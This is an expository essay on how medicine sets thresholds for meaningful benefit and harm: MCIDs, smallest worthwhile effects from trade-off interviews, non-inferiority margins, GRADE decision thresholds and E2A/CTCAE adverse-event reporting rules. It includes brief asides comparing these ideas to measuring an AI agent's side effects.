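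The main results looked more impressive because Cipriani and colleagues counted responders, patients whose depression score fell by at least half. The odds of responding were 1.37 times as high as on placebo for the weakest drug, reboxetine, and 2.13 times as high for the strongest, amitriptyline. If 35% of patients respond to placebo, 42% would respond to reboxetine and 53% to amitriptyline. The analysis is consistent with Kirsch's. With normally distributed scores, a drug that improves every patient's score by 0.30 standard deviations more than placebo can raise the share of responders by up to 12 percentage points, depending on the cut-off.

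Critics of antidepressants have also proposed a stricter threshold. In *Empirically derived criteria cast doubt on the clinical significance of antidepressant-placebo differences* (2015), Moncrieff and Kirsch compared Hamilton scores with clinicians' overall ratings of improvement. Clinicians could not detect a change of 3 points, and a rating of "minimal improvement" corresponded to a change of 7 points. Moncrieff and Kirsch then required a 7-point difference between drug and placebo.

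Hieronymus, Jauhar and colleagues (2020), in *One (effect) size does not fit at all*, objected that the 7 points measure how far one patient's score falls during treatment, including any improvement that would have happened anyway. They also showed that the requirement is nearly impossible to meet. Most placebo groups finish a trial with an average score below 14, so the drug group would have to average below 7. Doctors regard 7 or less as remission, and healthy volunteers score about 3. Almost every patient would have to recover within six or eight weeks for the drug to count as minimally effective. This is a convincing case against applying the 7-point threshold to groups, but it doesn't show that a 2-point difference matters.

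Hieronymus and colleagues add that the total score on the Hamilton scale may understate the benefit. The scale includes questions about digestion and sexual function, which antidepressants can disturb, so side effects can offset some of the improvement in mood when the items are added up. In pooled data from 6,669 patients, the advantage over placebo was 0.40 standard deviations for depressed mood but 0.27 for the total score.

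They also suspect that antidepressants work very well for some patients and hardly at all for others, and they prefer to count patients who respond or recover. They argue that these counts are informative because the drugs raise the shares who respond and who fully recover by similar amounts. But the same benefit for every patient could also produce similar increases. If 35% of patients on placebo responded and 25% fully recovered, an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for everyone would raise these shares by about 12 and 10 percentage points.

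Later work has produced more thresholds but has not ended the dispute. *Efficacy of new-generation antidepressants assessed with the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale* reported an average advantage of 2.07 points on the Hamilton scale and compared it with thresholds of about 4 points based on patients' ratings and 7 based on clinicians'. In *Estimates of the minimal important difference to evaluate the clinical significance*, Hengartner and Plöderl (2021) collected anchor-based and distribution-based estimates for several measures.

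| Measure | Range of estimated thresholds | Most likely threshold | Average advantage over placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton scale, 17 questions | 3 to 8 | 3 to 5 | 2 |
| Hamilton scale, 6 questions | 2 to 4 | Not narrowed further | 1.5 |
| Montgomery–Åsberg scale | 3 to 9 | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Beck Depression Inventory | 3 to 9 | 3 to 6 | 2 |
| Mental health score of the SF-36 | Single estimate | About 5 | 3 to 5 |

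Hengartner and Plöderl conclude that antidepressants consistently fail to exceed even the lowest thresholds for the common depression scales, so the drugs' clinical significance remains uncertain. The table supports this, but the margins vary. On the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, the average advantage equals the lowest threshold. On the SF-36, which measures quality of life, the highest estimate of the advantage reaches the threshold. They also note that patients seem to care more about quality of life than about the core symptoms of depression.

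Reviewers still use the old criterion, which Hieronymus and colleagues say NICE "once endorsed". A 2025 review of one antidepressant, *The risks of adverse events with mirtazapine for adults*, found an average advantage of 2.77 points in seven trials and noted that this was below 3. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.60 to 3.94, so the true advantage could easily be on either side of the threshold.

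Both sides accept that the average advantage is around 2 points on the Hamilton scale. If every patient gets those 2 points, the benefit is smaller than any threshold Hengartner and Plöderl found. If some patients get much more, the drugs matter a great deal to them. Six-week trials that give each patient either a drug or a placebo can't show which is true, and a more precise MCID wouldn't either.

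### Lecanemab and the slowing of a decline

Lecanemab is an antibody that reduces amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In a trial that van Dyck and colleagues published in 2022, clinicians rated people with early disease on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, where higher scores are worse. Over 18 months, scores worsened by an average of 1.66 points on placebo and 1.21 on lecanemab, a difference of 0.45 points. Published thresholds for a meaningful decline on this scale start at about 1 point, so critics argued that patients and families would not notice the benefit.

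Liu, Senn and Howard (2025), in *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, reject the argument that those thresholds are for individuals and should never be applied to a difference between groups. They trace this argument through several papers on Alzheimer's trials. If a drug gives everyone the same benefit, the average effect equals the effect on each patient. The average also contains much less random error than any one patient's change. They think the debate should stay on whether the average difference is large enough to be noticeable and valuable, given the treatment's risks and costs.

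They particularly criticize trials that count how many patients in each group passed a threshold for meaningful decline. In their simulated trial, scores worsen by an average of 1.5 points on placebo and 1.0 on the drug, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and a decline of at least 0.75 points counts as meaningful. If the changes are normally distributed, 86% of the placebo group and 64% of the treated group decline meaningfully. (Liu and colleagues give a smaller gap, of about 15 percentage points.) A company could advertise the drop from 86% to 64% as a 25% reduction in the risk of meaningful decline, even though the drug helped every patient by only 0.5 points, less than the threshold. They call it "causal fraud" to present such a reduction as the drug's effect on individuals.

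A stronger reply is that slowing a decline can't be judged like an improvement. The placebo group lost only 1.66 points in 18 months, so a drug that stopped the disease would have shown a benefit of 1.66 points. To reach a threshold of 1 point, a drug would have to prevent 60% of the decline. The thresholds come from clinicians' judgements of how much worsening is meaningful for a patient, not how much of a decline is worth preventing.

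Supporters therefore often describe the result as a percentage or as time. Lecanemab reduced the decline by 27% (0.45/1.66). At the placebo group's rate, 0.45 points is about five months of decline. If the drug keeps slowing the disease at the same rate, the difference would reach 1 point after about 40 months.

According to Liu and colleagues, expressing the benefit as time saved assumes that early Alzheimer's disease progresses at a constant rate, and expressing it as a percentage assumes that the drug changes the course of the disease, so that its benefit accumulates. They consider both assumptions unsupported so far. If lecanemab gives patients a single gain that never grows, the difference will still be 0.45 points after 40 months. The fixed threshold was therefore a poor test of the drug, but the case for a larger benefit depends on what happens after the trial's 18 months.

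### Small shifts in large populations

An effect too small for any individual to notice can still be worth having. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the best-known argument for this in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). People at low or moderate risk of a disease such as stroke can account for most of the cases because there are so many of them. A slight reduction in everyone's risk can therefore prevent more disease than a large reduction among the few people at high risk.

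Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 have a 10% chance of a stroke over the next ten years, and the other 9,000 have a 2% chance. The first group will have about 100 strokes and the second about 180. A treatment that halves the risk in the high-risk group prevents 50 strokes. A small fall in everyone's blood pressure that cuts all the risks by a fifth prevents 56. Yet for each person in the larger group, the risk falls only from 2% to 1.6%, and 249 out of 250 of them get nothing from it. Rose called this the prevention paradox.

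Such a small fall in blood pressure would not meet an MCID based on what patients notice. But the average alone isn't enough to predict the benefit. Guyatt and colleagues cite alcohol research that found that a change in a population's average consumption doesn't show how the number of heavy drinkers has changed.

Rose's argument depends on the small shifts leading to events that matter a great deal to the people involved. A prevented stroke is a large benefit to somebody, even if nobody can identify the person. The extra responders in the worked example are different, because moving from a gain of 0.4 points to one of 0.65 may make little difference to a patient's life, however many patients do it. A small average benefit from lecanemab would be easier to defend if it led to fewer people needing residential care, which a trial could count directly. Anyone adding up an AI agent's small side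 effects over many runs also needs to check what they lead to, since only some will combine into serious harm.

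## How large must a benefit be to justify its harms and costs?

The 1989 definition of the MCID sets aside side effects and cost, so a treatment can meet the threshold and still not be worth having. According to Flood and colleagues, Wang and others found in 2022 that 65 of the 95 articles that defined the term used a version that doesn't mention side effects or cost. The threshold still leaves out harms in these versions, but readers no longer get a warning about it.

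A benefit can be noticeable without being worthwhile. For *Three approaches to determining clinically meaningful benefit on the Cohen‐Mansfield Agitation Inventory*, researchers asked experts, mostly British doctors, about dementia patients who had become less agitated. An average of 83% agreed that a 4-point improvement on an agitation scale was noticeable, but only 62% agreed that it would have been worthwhile if the patient had been taking risperidone, an antipsychotic.

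Some researchers therefore estimate a different threshold, the smallest worthwhile effect. This is the smallest benefit over the alternative that patients say would justify a treatment's harms, costs and inconvenience. *Using the benefit-harm trade-off method to determine the smallest worthwhile effect*, a study of people with spinal cord injuries, sets three requirements for a useful estimate: it must mainly reflect the patient's view, concern a specific treatment, and describe what the treatment adds to the improvement that would have happened anyway. The 7-point criterion for antidepressants fails the last requirement because it was based on one patient's total change.

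### The trade-off interview

The usual method is to offer people a treatment at different levels of benefit and find the point at which they change their minds. Hansford, Buchbinder and colleagues (2025), in *The smallest worthwhile effect on pain and function for rotator cuff repair*, did this in an online survey about an operation to repair damaged shoulder tendons. The survey had five steps:

1. The researchers described the operation and an alternative, including the costs, risks and inconvenience of each. They told participants that the alternative would improve symptoms by 20% on average within six months.
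2. They asked whether the operation would be worthwhile if it led to total recovery. Anyone who said no skipped the remaining steps.
3. They asked how much improvement in pain and function the operation would have to provide on top of the 20%.
4. They asked whether it would still be worthwhile if the improvement were 10 percentage points smaller, and repeated this until the participant said no.
5. They recorded the last improvement the participant had accepted.

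A participant who asks for 60%, then accepts 50% and 40% but refuses 30%, has a smallest worthwhile effect of 40%. The median among participants willing to consider the operation was also 40%, whether the alternative was nonsurgical treatment or a lesser operation that leaves the tendons unrepaired. About a third of the 56 participants would not have the repair even for a total recovery.

On a 100-point shoulder questionnaire, a 40% improvement was 28 points for the average participant. Hansford and colleagues describe this as larger than the questionnaire's published MCIDs, but those range from 13.5 to 28, so it only equals the highest. The number of points also depends on how bad the symptoms are at the start, so a 40% improvement could be 20 points for someone with milder symptoms.

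The researchers are using the result to plan a trial of the operation. Designing the trial to detect 28 points instead of 13.5 reduces the number of patients it needs by about three-quarters. Hansford and colleagues argue that the smaller trial has little downside, because patients are unlikely to want an operation whose benefit is too small for it to detect. This is true of the typical participant, but a quarter of those who would consider the repair over the lesser operation would accept an extra improvement of 20% or less. A trial designed around the median could miss a benefit that these people would want.

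### Cold remedies and back pain

An early study of this kind, *Using Benefit Harm Tradeoffs to Estimate Sufficiently Important Difference* (Barrett, Brown and colleagues, 2005), was about the common cold. The researchers used "sufficiently important difference" to mean the benefit that people consider enough to justify a treatment's costs and risks. They interviewed 149 people in person, at the start of a cold and again after it cleared up, and another 162 by telephone. Each interview covered four treatments, modelled on vitamin C, the herb echinacea, zinc lozenges and the unapproved antiviral drug pleconaril. The researchers kept each treatment's costs and risks the same and varied how much it would shorten the cold.

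In *Benefit Harm Trade-Offs Estimate Sufficiently Important Difference for Common Cold Treatments*, Barrett and Brown (2005) interviewed another 193 people about how much milder a cold would have to be to justify a treatment's harms and costs.

| Treatment | Average reduction in length required | Would take it without any reduction in length | Would refuse it even for a four-day reduction | Average reduction in severity required |
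|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin C | 26 hours | 31% | 5% | 24% |
| Echinacea | 37 hours | 23% | 9% | 32% |
| Zinc lozenges | 65 hours | 9% | 24% | 45% |
| Pleconaril | 83 hours | 6% | 48% | 56% |

People wanted the antiviral to shorten a cold by about three times as much as they wanted from vitamin C. A single MCID for the length of a cold could not have captured this difference, because an hour less of a cold is the same benefit whichever remedy produces it. Side effects, price, the form of the medicine and the trouble of getting to a doctor or pharmacy all seemed to affect the answers, while the severity of the cold did not. The average for the antiviral is hard to interpret because nearly half of the answers were refusals. Those people may have wanted a five-day reduction, or may not have wanted the drug at all.

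Studies of back pain give a better idea of whether the results can be repeated. Ferreira, Herbert and colleagues (2013), in *The smallest worthwhile effect of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and physiotherapy*, interviewed people seeking care for chronic back pain. For anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, the median requirement was 30% more improvement in pain than would occur without treatment, and for physiotherapy it was 20%. Hansford, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *The smallest worthwhile effect on pain intensity of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, recruited 230 Australians with chronic back pain through social media. The medians were 27.5% for the drugs and 20% for exercise. Another 116 people, whose back pain was recent, wanted a 30% reduction from the drugs.

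Individual answers vary widely, even though the medians agree well. In the 2023 study, the middle half of the answers about drugs for chronic pain ran from 10% to 50%. A drug that reduced pain by 25% more than no treatment would fall just short of the median, yet many participants would take it.

### Depression and Alzheimer's disease

Sahker, Furukawa and colleagues recently applied the method to antidepressants, whose average benefits caused so much argument. In *Estimating the smallest worthwhile difference of antidepressants*, they surveyed 935 people in the UK and the US. They explained that about 30 in 100 depressed people respond within two months without treatment, meaning that their symptoms fall by at least half, and asked how many would have to respond on antidepressants to make the drugs worthwhile. They compared the drugs with no treatment because patients cannot choose a placebo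 in practice.

Sahker, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the smallest worthwhile difference of recommended psychotherapies for depression*, recruited 526 people for a similar survey. In Japan, Tajika, Omae and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance and expectations for Lecanemab*, asked 658 people about the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab and described its side effects and cost. The depression figures in the table are for people with at least moderate symptoms who were not in treatment. All the figures exclude people who would refuse the treatment however large its benefit.

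| Treatment | Benefit | Extra people per 100 who benefit, according to the researchers | Median number required | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressants | Response within two months | 15 | 20 | 10 to 30 |
| Psychotherapy | Response within two months | 15 | 20 | 10 to 35 |
| Lecanemab | Cognitive function maintained for a year | 8 | 15 | 5 to 20 |

In both depression surveys, the actual benefit of antidepressants was enough for about one person in three. Reporting that share is more informative than saying antidepressants fall short of the threshold, because people can reasonably differ in how much benefit they want.

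The figures depend on how researchers treat refusals. In the antidepressant survey, 20 of the 124 depressed people who were not in treatment would refuse the drugs even if everyone responded to them. Counting them raises the median from 20 to 25. Tajika and colleagues report that nearly half of their respondents found lecanemab's current benefit worthwhile for a family member. Their figure excludes 125 people who would refuse the drug even if it worked for everyone, and including them lowers the share to 39%. Their figure also counts people who required a benefit for 10 extra patients per 100 as satisfied with 8.

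A deeper problem with the lecanemab survey is that it describes the benefit by counting responders. In the trial, patients on the drug declined by 1.35 points less than those on placebo over twelve months, on a 70-point cognitive test. Tajika and colleagues converted the averages into percentages of patients who maintained cognitive function, which they defined as declining by less than 3 points, an MCID for the test. The results were 57% on lecanemab and 49% on placebo. As in the earlier examples, a uniform benefit of 1.35 points could produce the same percentages. Respondents probably imagined eight people in every 100 being spared a decline, and might have wanted a larger benefit from a drug that slowed everyone's decline slightly.

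### How far to trust the answers

Some people change their answers when researchers ask again. In the first round of the lecanemab survey, about 30% of respondents said they would accept the drug even if it had no effect. Surprised, Tajika and colleagues repeated the questions four months later. Of the 204 people who answered again, only 111 still gave zero as their threshold for a family member or for someone else. Many of those who explained their answer wrote about hope, or about their fear of dementia and of burdening their families. These are understandable reasons for wanting a treatment, but they don't show how large a benefit would justify its harms.

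Hansford and colleagues repeated their shoulder survey after one week, and fewer than half of the participants replied. The reliability of the answers was 0.76 for one comparison and 0.60 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.82) for the other. Ferreira and colleagues found no difference between their estimates before treatment and four weeks later. This is reassuring, but individuals could have changed their answers in opposite directions without changing the group estimate.

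The benefit people require also depends on how the harms are described. Apel, Scheel-Barteit and colleagues (2026), in *Public thresholds for antidepressant effectiveness and adverse drug reaction rates*, asked 208 people in Germany to imagine being moderately depressed, with a score of 34 on the 60-point Montgomery–Åsberg scale. For each of 15 side effects, participants chose how far the score would have to fall for them to tolerate it. The average required fall was 14.9 points for loss of appetite and 23.5 for seizures, and 127 people would not accept seizures under any circumstances. But the researchers did not establish whether participants thought of a side effect as certain or possible. Someone might reasonably refuse a drug that always causes seizures but accept one that causes them in one patient in a thousand.

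Apel and colleagues contrast these answers with antidepressants' average benefit of about 3 points over placebo. The comparison has the same flaw as the 7-point criterion, because participants were choosing a total fall from a starting score of 34, not an improvement over placebo.

Some evidence also supports the method. Sahker and colleagues randomly assigned people in the antidepressant survey to one of two sequences of questions and found no difference in the results, so the order of the offers alone does not explain the answers. In the German survey, people who had taken antidepressants did not set significantly different thresholds from those who had not. This suggests that answers about an imagined treatment are not wildly unrealistic, though what people say they would accept may still differ from what they would do.

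A discrete choice experiment is another way to measure the trade-off. People choose between hypothetical treatments that vary in their benefits and burdens, and a statistical model estimates how much weight they give each benefit and burden. This can separate the effects of price and nausea, which a trade-off interview combines in one number. Sahker and colleagues preferred the interview because it is easier to understand.

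*The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial* calls the trade-off interview the most robust way to set a smallest worthwhile effect. If researchers can't conduct one, it recommends that a panel including patients agree on a value after considering the time, cost and possible harms. An MCID leaves someone else to decide how much extra benefit would make up for a treatment's drawbacks. Even if some interview answers are unreliable, the people who will have to live with those drawbacks are better placed to decide.

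### Giving up some benefit for other advantages

Sometimes the new treatment is gentler than the standard one, and patients must decide how much benefit they would give up to get it. Researchers test such treatments in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that the new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. *Exploring different objectives in non-inferiority trials* gives the example of a trial of a much shorter treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Patients might accept a slightly lower chance of a cure in exchange for many fewer months of it.

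*Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* describes a method for setting the margin that the FDA recommended in 2016. Suppose earlier trials found that a standard painkiller relieved pain in 20 more patients per 100 than a placebo did, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 28. Researchers take the cautious figure of 12 and typically require the new drug to preserve at least half of it, which gives

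margin = 12 − (0.5 × 12) = 6 patients per 100

If the new trial finds that the new drug helps 2 fewer patients per 100 than the standard one, the drug passes when the confidence interval runs from 1 more to 5 fewer, but not when it extends to 7 fewer.

This calculation makes it unlikely that a new drug will pass when it is little better than a placebo. But the new drug's advantages don't appear anywhere in it, so the margin would be 6 whether the drug avoided a mild headache or a stomach ulcer. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* suggests that researchers also ask how large an advantage for the standard treatment would be acceptable in light of the new one's other benefits. That is the trade-off interview in reverse, and patients could answer it. (AI researchers have proposed a similar allowance, called slack, for the task performance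 an agent may give up to avoid side effects.)

Patients seldom have a say in the margin of a non-inferiority trial, which is how much worse than the existing treatment a new one may be and still be accepted. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a review, found that patients' values were part of the justification for the margin in 0.3% of trials published in 2014 and 20.7% of those published in 2019. Even in 2019, only 57% of the trials gave any reason for the size of the margin.

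A badly chosen margin can permit a lot of harm. *Interpreting Non-Inferiority Across Effect Scales* points out that if 10% of patients have a bad outcome on the standard treatment, a margin of 15 percentage points allows the new treatment to raise this to 25%. *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?* discusses a heart trial whose margin would have allowed up to 30% more deaths than the standard treatment. It also cites a review of 67 trials that counted deaths, in which margins ranged from 0.4% to 19%.

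Despite these faults, a margin commits researchers to a maximum acceptable loss before they know the result. Without one, they could see how much worse the new treatment was and then decide that the difference was tolerable. In 95% of trials in 2019, researchers set the margin before assigning patients to treatments.

### GRADE's thresholds for benefits and harms

Panels that write medical guidelines must weigh many outcomes at once. Many use GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence and turning it into recommendations, and describe each effect of a treatment as trivial, small, moderate or large. *GRADE Guidance* (2025) explains how to set the boundaries between these categories, for harms as well as benefits.

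One way is to use a formula. Suzumura, Jahn and colleagues (2026), in *Decision thresholds for benefit-risk judgments*, explain that it starts from an outcome's disutility, a measure of how bad the outcome is, from 0 for full health to 1 for death. The thresholds are differences in risk:

trivial/small = 0.073 − 0.061 × *disutility*

small/moderate = 0.180 − 0.146 × *disutility*

moderate/large = 0.338 − 0.271 × *disutility*

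Thresholds are lower for worse outcomes. Suzumura and colleagues compare a blood clot in a deep vein, which has a disutility of 0.42, with bleeding inside the skull, at 0.88.

| Boundary, in events per 1,000 people | Deep vein clot | Bleeding inside the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial/small | 47 | 19 |
| Small/moderate | 119 | 52 |
| Moderate/large | 224 | 100 |

A treatment that prevents 70 clots per 1,000 people has a small benefit, while one that causes 70 more bleeds per 1,000 has a moderate harm. The formula is the same for both, but the labels differ because bleeds are rated as more serious than clots. Unlike an MCID, this method sets a separate threshold for harms.

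The numbers in the formula come from an experiment by Morgano, Wiercioch and colleagues (2025), in *Defining decision thresholds for judgments on health benefits and harms*. They randomly assigned case scenarios to clinicians, researchers, patient representatives and members of the public, and asked which differences in risk counted as small or moderate. Of 409 participants, 288 rated at least one scenario. Morgano and colleagues also compared the thresholds with past judgements by guideline panels. If the two agree, the formula reproduces what panels usually decide, but panels could still be consistently too tolerant of some harms.

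For death, the formula puts the boundary between trivial and small at 12 per 1,000. A treatment that caused 10 extra deaths per 1,000 patients would therefore have a "trivial" effect on mortality, and few patients would agree with that description. The fall in blood pressure used to illustrate Rose's argument would also count as trivial, because it prevented only 5.6 strokes per 1,000 people. Suzumura and colleagues caution that the numbers come from hypothetical scenarios and may not suit every context.

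Panels can also set thresholds by surveying their members or other experts. Under the *European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol* for gallbladder inflammation, each panellist will consider a series of effects, such as 50 fewer hospital readmissions per 1,000 patients, and judge whether most people would call each one important or trivial. The threshold lies where the panellist's judgement changes from important to trivial. The wording of a survey can influence the result. *Developing IBD Outcome Effect Size Thresholds to Inform Research*, a survey about bowel disease, showed participants 10% as an example of a threshold for a small effect, which may have drawn their answers towards 10%.

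GRADE advises comparing thresholds from the formula with those from experts and explaining any large discrepancy. The experts should set their thresholds before they see the treatment's results, so that they can't adjust them to suit a conclusion. This makes a panel's reasoning easier to check and its labels more consistent across guidelines.

The labels still don't determine whether a treatment is worth having. Suppose a treatment prevents 50 clots per 1,000 people and causes 50 bleeds inside the skull. Both effects are small by the formula, but the bleeds are more than twice as bad as the clots by GRADE's own measure of disutility, so most people would be better off without the treatment.

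## How does medicine decide which side effects to record, report and disclose?

GRADE's thresholds are for panels that already know roughly what a treatment does. Before that, someone has to notice each harm, record it and decide whether to warn regulators, other doctors and patients. Medicine has separate rules for these steps, and the main ones don't use an MCID.

The central rule for drugs still in trials is E2A, a guideline that the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) adopted in 1994 to give drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the US a common standard. The American edition is the FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995). The guideline contains no threshold for how large a harm must be. Its closest wording is that a company should alert regulators if a known serious reaction becomes more frequent and the increase is "judged to be clinically important". It leaves this to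 medical and scientific judgement and gives no method for setting a threshold.

In their 1989 definition of the MCID, Jaeschke and colleagues tied importance to a change in the patient's management. Similarly, under E2A companies should quickly pass on information that would justify considering a change in how doctors give the drug or how researchers run the trial. However, nobody turns this criterion into a score.

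### Recording and grading

E2A defines an adverse event as anything medically unwelcome that happens to a patient who has received a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. This includes a sprained ankle, or an abnormal blood test result in a patient with no symptoms. An event counts as an adverse reaction only if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The guideline also recommends abandoning the term "side effect", which people had used for welcome effects as well as harmful ones.

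In cancer trials, staff grade the severity of each adverse event from 1 to 5 using the National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025). The table shows what each grade means in general and for two specific events.

| Grade | General meaning | Headache | Bleeding inside the skull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, no treatment needed | Mild pain | Mild symptoms, or found only on examination; no treatment needed |
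| 2 | Moderate, or limits tasks such as shopping and managing money | Moderate pain, or limits such tasks | Moderate symptoms, treatment needed |
| 3 | Severe but not immediately life-threatening; may need hospital care or limit washing and dressing | Severe pain, or limits washing and dressing | Needs hospital care or an invasive procedure |
| 4 | Life-threatening, urgent treatment needed | No such grade | Life-threatening, urgent treatment needed |
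| 5 | Death | No such grade | Death |

The grades work well for comparing two headaches but less well for comparing a headache with a different side effect. Brain fog can't be graded higher than 2, and cardiac arrest can't be graded lower than 4. Some grades have little to do with how the patient feels. Anaemia reaches grade 3 when haemoglobin falls below 8 grams per decilitre, even if the patient has no symptoms. Others depend on what the doctor does. A raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, moves from grade 1 to grade 3 when a doctor starts steroids, so a doctor who prescribes steroids readily will record more grade 3 events.

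The criteria listed 49 terms for adverse events in 1982, more than 900 in 2003 and 790 in the current version, according to slides from SWOG (2025), an American network that runs cancer trials. But the National Cancer Institute instructs trial teams to document only events that the trial's protocol requires and that are "clinically relevant". Somebody therefore judges whether an event is important before anyone grades it.

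### Severe and serious events

The grade does not determine whether a company must report an event urgently. That depends first on whether the event is serious, which under E2A means that it does at least one of the following:

- results in death
- threatens the patient's life
- requires admission to hospital or a longer stay there
- results in lasting or significant disability
- is a birth defect

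The FDA's edition includes a note distinguishing "severe" from "serious", because people confuse them. Severity is the intensity of an event, while seriousness depends on its outcome or the action it requires. For example, a headache so bad that the patient cannot wash or dress is grade 3, the highest grade for a headache. If the patient recovers at home after a day in bed, the event is severe but not serious.

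Aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow makes too few blood cells, can be a more serious event than one that makes the patient feel much worse. It can be only grade 2, and the patient may feel little worse than tired. But doctors can also classify an event as serious if it might endanger the patient or need treatment to prevent one of the listed outcomes. E2A's examples include blood disorders and convulsions that don't lead to a hospital stay.

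This allowance for judgement matters because the other criteria cover only what happened. An event counts as life-threatening if the patient was at risk of death at the time, not if a more severe version might have killed them. The hospital admission criterion is also a weak point, because one hospital may keep a patient overnight for observation when another would send the same patient home, and the event would automatically count as serious only at the first.

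A fixed list is still easier to apply than a threshold, because two people can usually agree on whether a patient died or went into hospital without first deciding how many points on a scale would matter. The list also works for harms that nobody foresaw, for which no questionnaire or MCID would exist.

### Unexpected events and possible causes

A serious event needs an urgent report only if it is also unexpected and the drug may have caused it.

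An event is unexpected if its nature or severity doesn't match what the company has already documented about the drug. Before approval, the relevant document is the investigator's brochure, which summarizes what is known about the drug for the doctors running the company's trials. A reaction that a pharmacologist could have predicted still counts as unexpected if nobody has observed and documented it. So does a worse or more specific form of a known reaction. If the brochure lists hepatitis, the first case of fulminant hepatitis, a sudden and often fatal form, is unexpected. Severity therefore affects the decision indirectly, though the severity grade does not determine it.

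Regulators differ on when a new reaction stops being unexpected. In the US and Europe, according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, this happens when the company amends the brochure. In Japan it happens as soon as the company has told the trial's doctors about the first case.

Deciding whether the drug caused an event is harder because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared without the drug, the same problem Senn raised about individual benefits. E2A requires only that either the doctor or the company reasonably suspects a connection. In a blinded trial, where neither knows which treatment the patient received, the guideline recommends revealing that patient's treatment before reporting. Otherwise regulators would receive reports of reactions to placebo.

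The invented cases below show how the tests combine for a drug in a trial.

| Case | Serious? | In the brochure? | Could the drug have caused it? | Urgent report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe headache, a day in bed | No | No | Yes | No |
| Short seizure at home, full recovery | Usually | No | Yes | Within 15 days |
| Life-threatening fulminant hepatitis | Yes | Only ordinary hepatitis | Yes | Within 7 days |
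| Hospital admission for a stomach bleed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinarily no |
| Hospital admission after a car crash, as a passenger | Yes | No | No | No |

Only the seizure needs an urgent report, even though the stomach bleed may be worse for the patient. These reports are meant to spread new information, and regulators already know about the bleeds. Leaving out known reactions could hide an increase in how often they occur, so E2A has a separate provision for clinically important increases.

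### Deadlines before and after approval

For a fatal or life-threatening reaction that meets the tests, the company must notify regulators within 7 calendar days of learning that the case qualifies and send a fuller report within another 8 days. For other serious, unexpected reactions, it has 15 calendar days to notify them. The first report requires only an identifiable patient, a suspect drug, an identifiable source and a qualifying event.

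Once a drug is on the market, companies follow a companion guideline from 2003, which ICH revised in September 2025. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, and the FDA issued its own edition, *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026), the same month. The revision leaves E2A in force for drugs still in development. It uses the same definition of a serious event and the same deadline of 15 calendar days for urgent reports.

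Several of its rules cover cases where a company is unsure. If a company can't decide whether a reaction is expected, it must treat it as unexpected. A death from a listed reaction also counts as unexpected unless the drug's label warns that the reaction can be fatal. When someone reports an event on their own initiative, the company must assume they suspect the drug, even if they don't mention a cause. The person may be a patient, relative or friend, and needs no medical training.

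These rules err towards over-reporting, but only for events that may be new and serious. Under both guidelines, non-serious events ordinarily need no urgent report, however many patients have them. For example, mild nausea in half of a drug's users would not trigger the 15-day deadline. Patients' own reports and published tables matter more for harms like this.

### Patients' reports of their side effects

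For most of the history of cancer trials, doctors and nurses graded patients' symptoms as well as their blood tests. Researchers have repeatedly found that clinicians underestimate symptoms. Clinicians tend to underestimate fatigue, which only the patient can feel, more than vomiting, which others can see. They also see patients mainly at appointments, when a bad week may already be over.

The National Cancer Institute therefore developed the PRO-CTCAE, a questionnaire in which patients report their own symptoms. It covers 78 symptoms, and researchers choose the ones relevant to their trial. Depending on the symptom, patients report how often they had it over the past week, how bad it was at its worst and how much it interfered with their usual activities. They answer all three questions about pain, so two patients with moderate pain can give different answers if it stops only one of them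 from working.

The questionnaire supplements the clinician's grades rather than replacing them, because clinicians can't feel a patient's nausea and patients can't feel a fall in their white blood cells. Asking patients also has benefits beyond more accurate records. When hospitals have monitored symptoms with questionnaires during routine cancer care, patients have kept to their treatment better, tolerated it better and lived longer.

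A long list of symptoms doesn't show how much the side effects matter as a whole. Many cancer trials therefore include a single statement from an older questionnaire, "I am bothered by side effects of treatment", and patients choose one of five answers from "not at all" to "very much". These answers come closer than any grade to measuring importance, because they can show that a patient with five mild side effects is more bothered than a patient with one severe one.

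But the answer doesn't show which side effect is bothering the patient, so the doctor has to ask further questions. Patients may also blame the drug for symptoms of the cancer. And those who are bothered most may stop treatment and stop answering, which would make a harsh drug look better over time.

Researchers could use this question as an anchor to find how much a symptom score changes when patients become more bothered. The study of PRO-CTCAE thresholds described earlier used a general cancer questionnaire as its anchor. A threshold found this way would help interpret a patient's answers, but reporting rules like E2A don't use one.

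### Frequency cut-offs in public records

Regulators see far more harms than the public does. For trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, the law requires researchers to list every type of serious event, but other events only if they affect more than 5% of participants. In a trial as large as the finerenone one, with about 3,000 patients per group, 150 patients on the drug could have the same non-serious side effect and the researchers would not have to list it.

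A frequency cut-off is simple and keeps tables short, but it is a poor guide to importance. A 5% cut-off, for example, would include a dry mouth that affects 6% of patients but could leave out a loss of taste that affects 4%, although many people would mind the loss of taste more.

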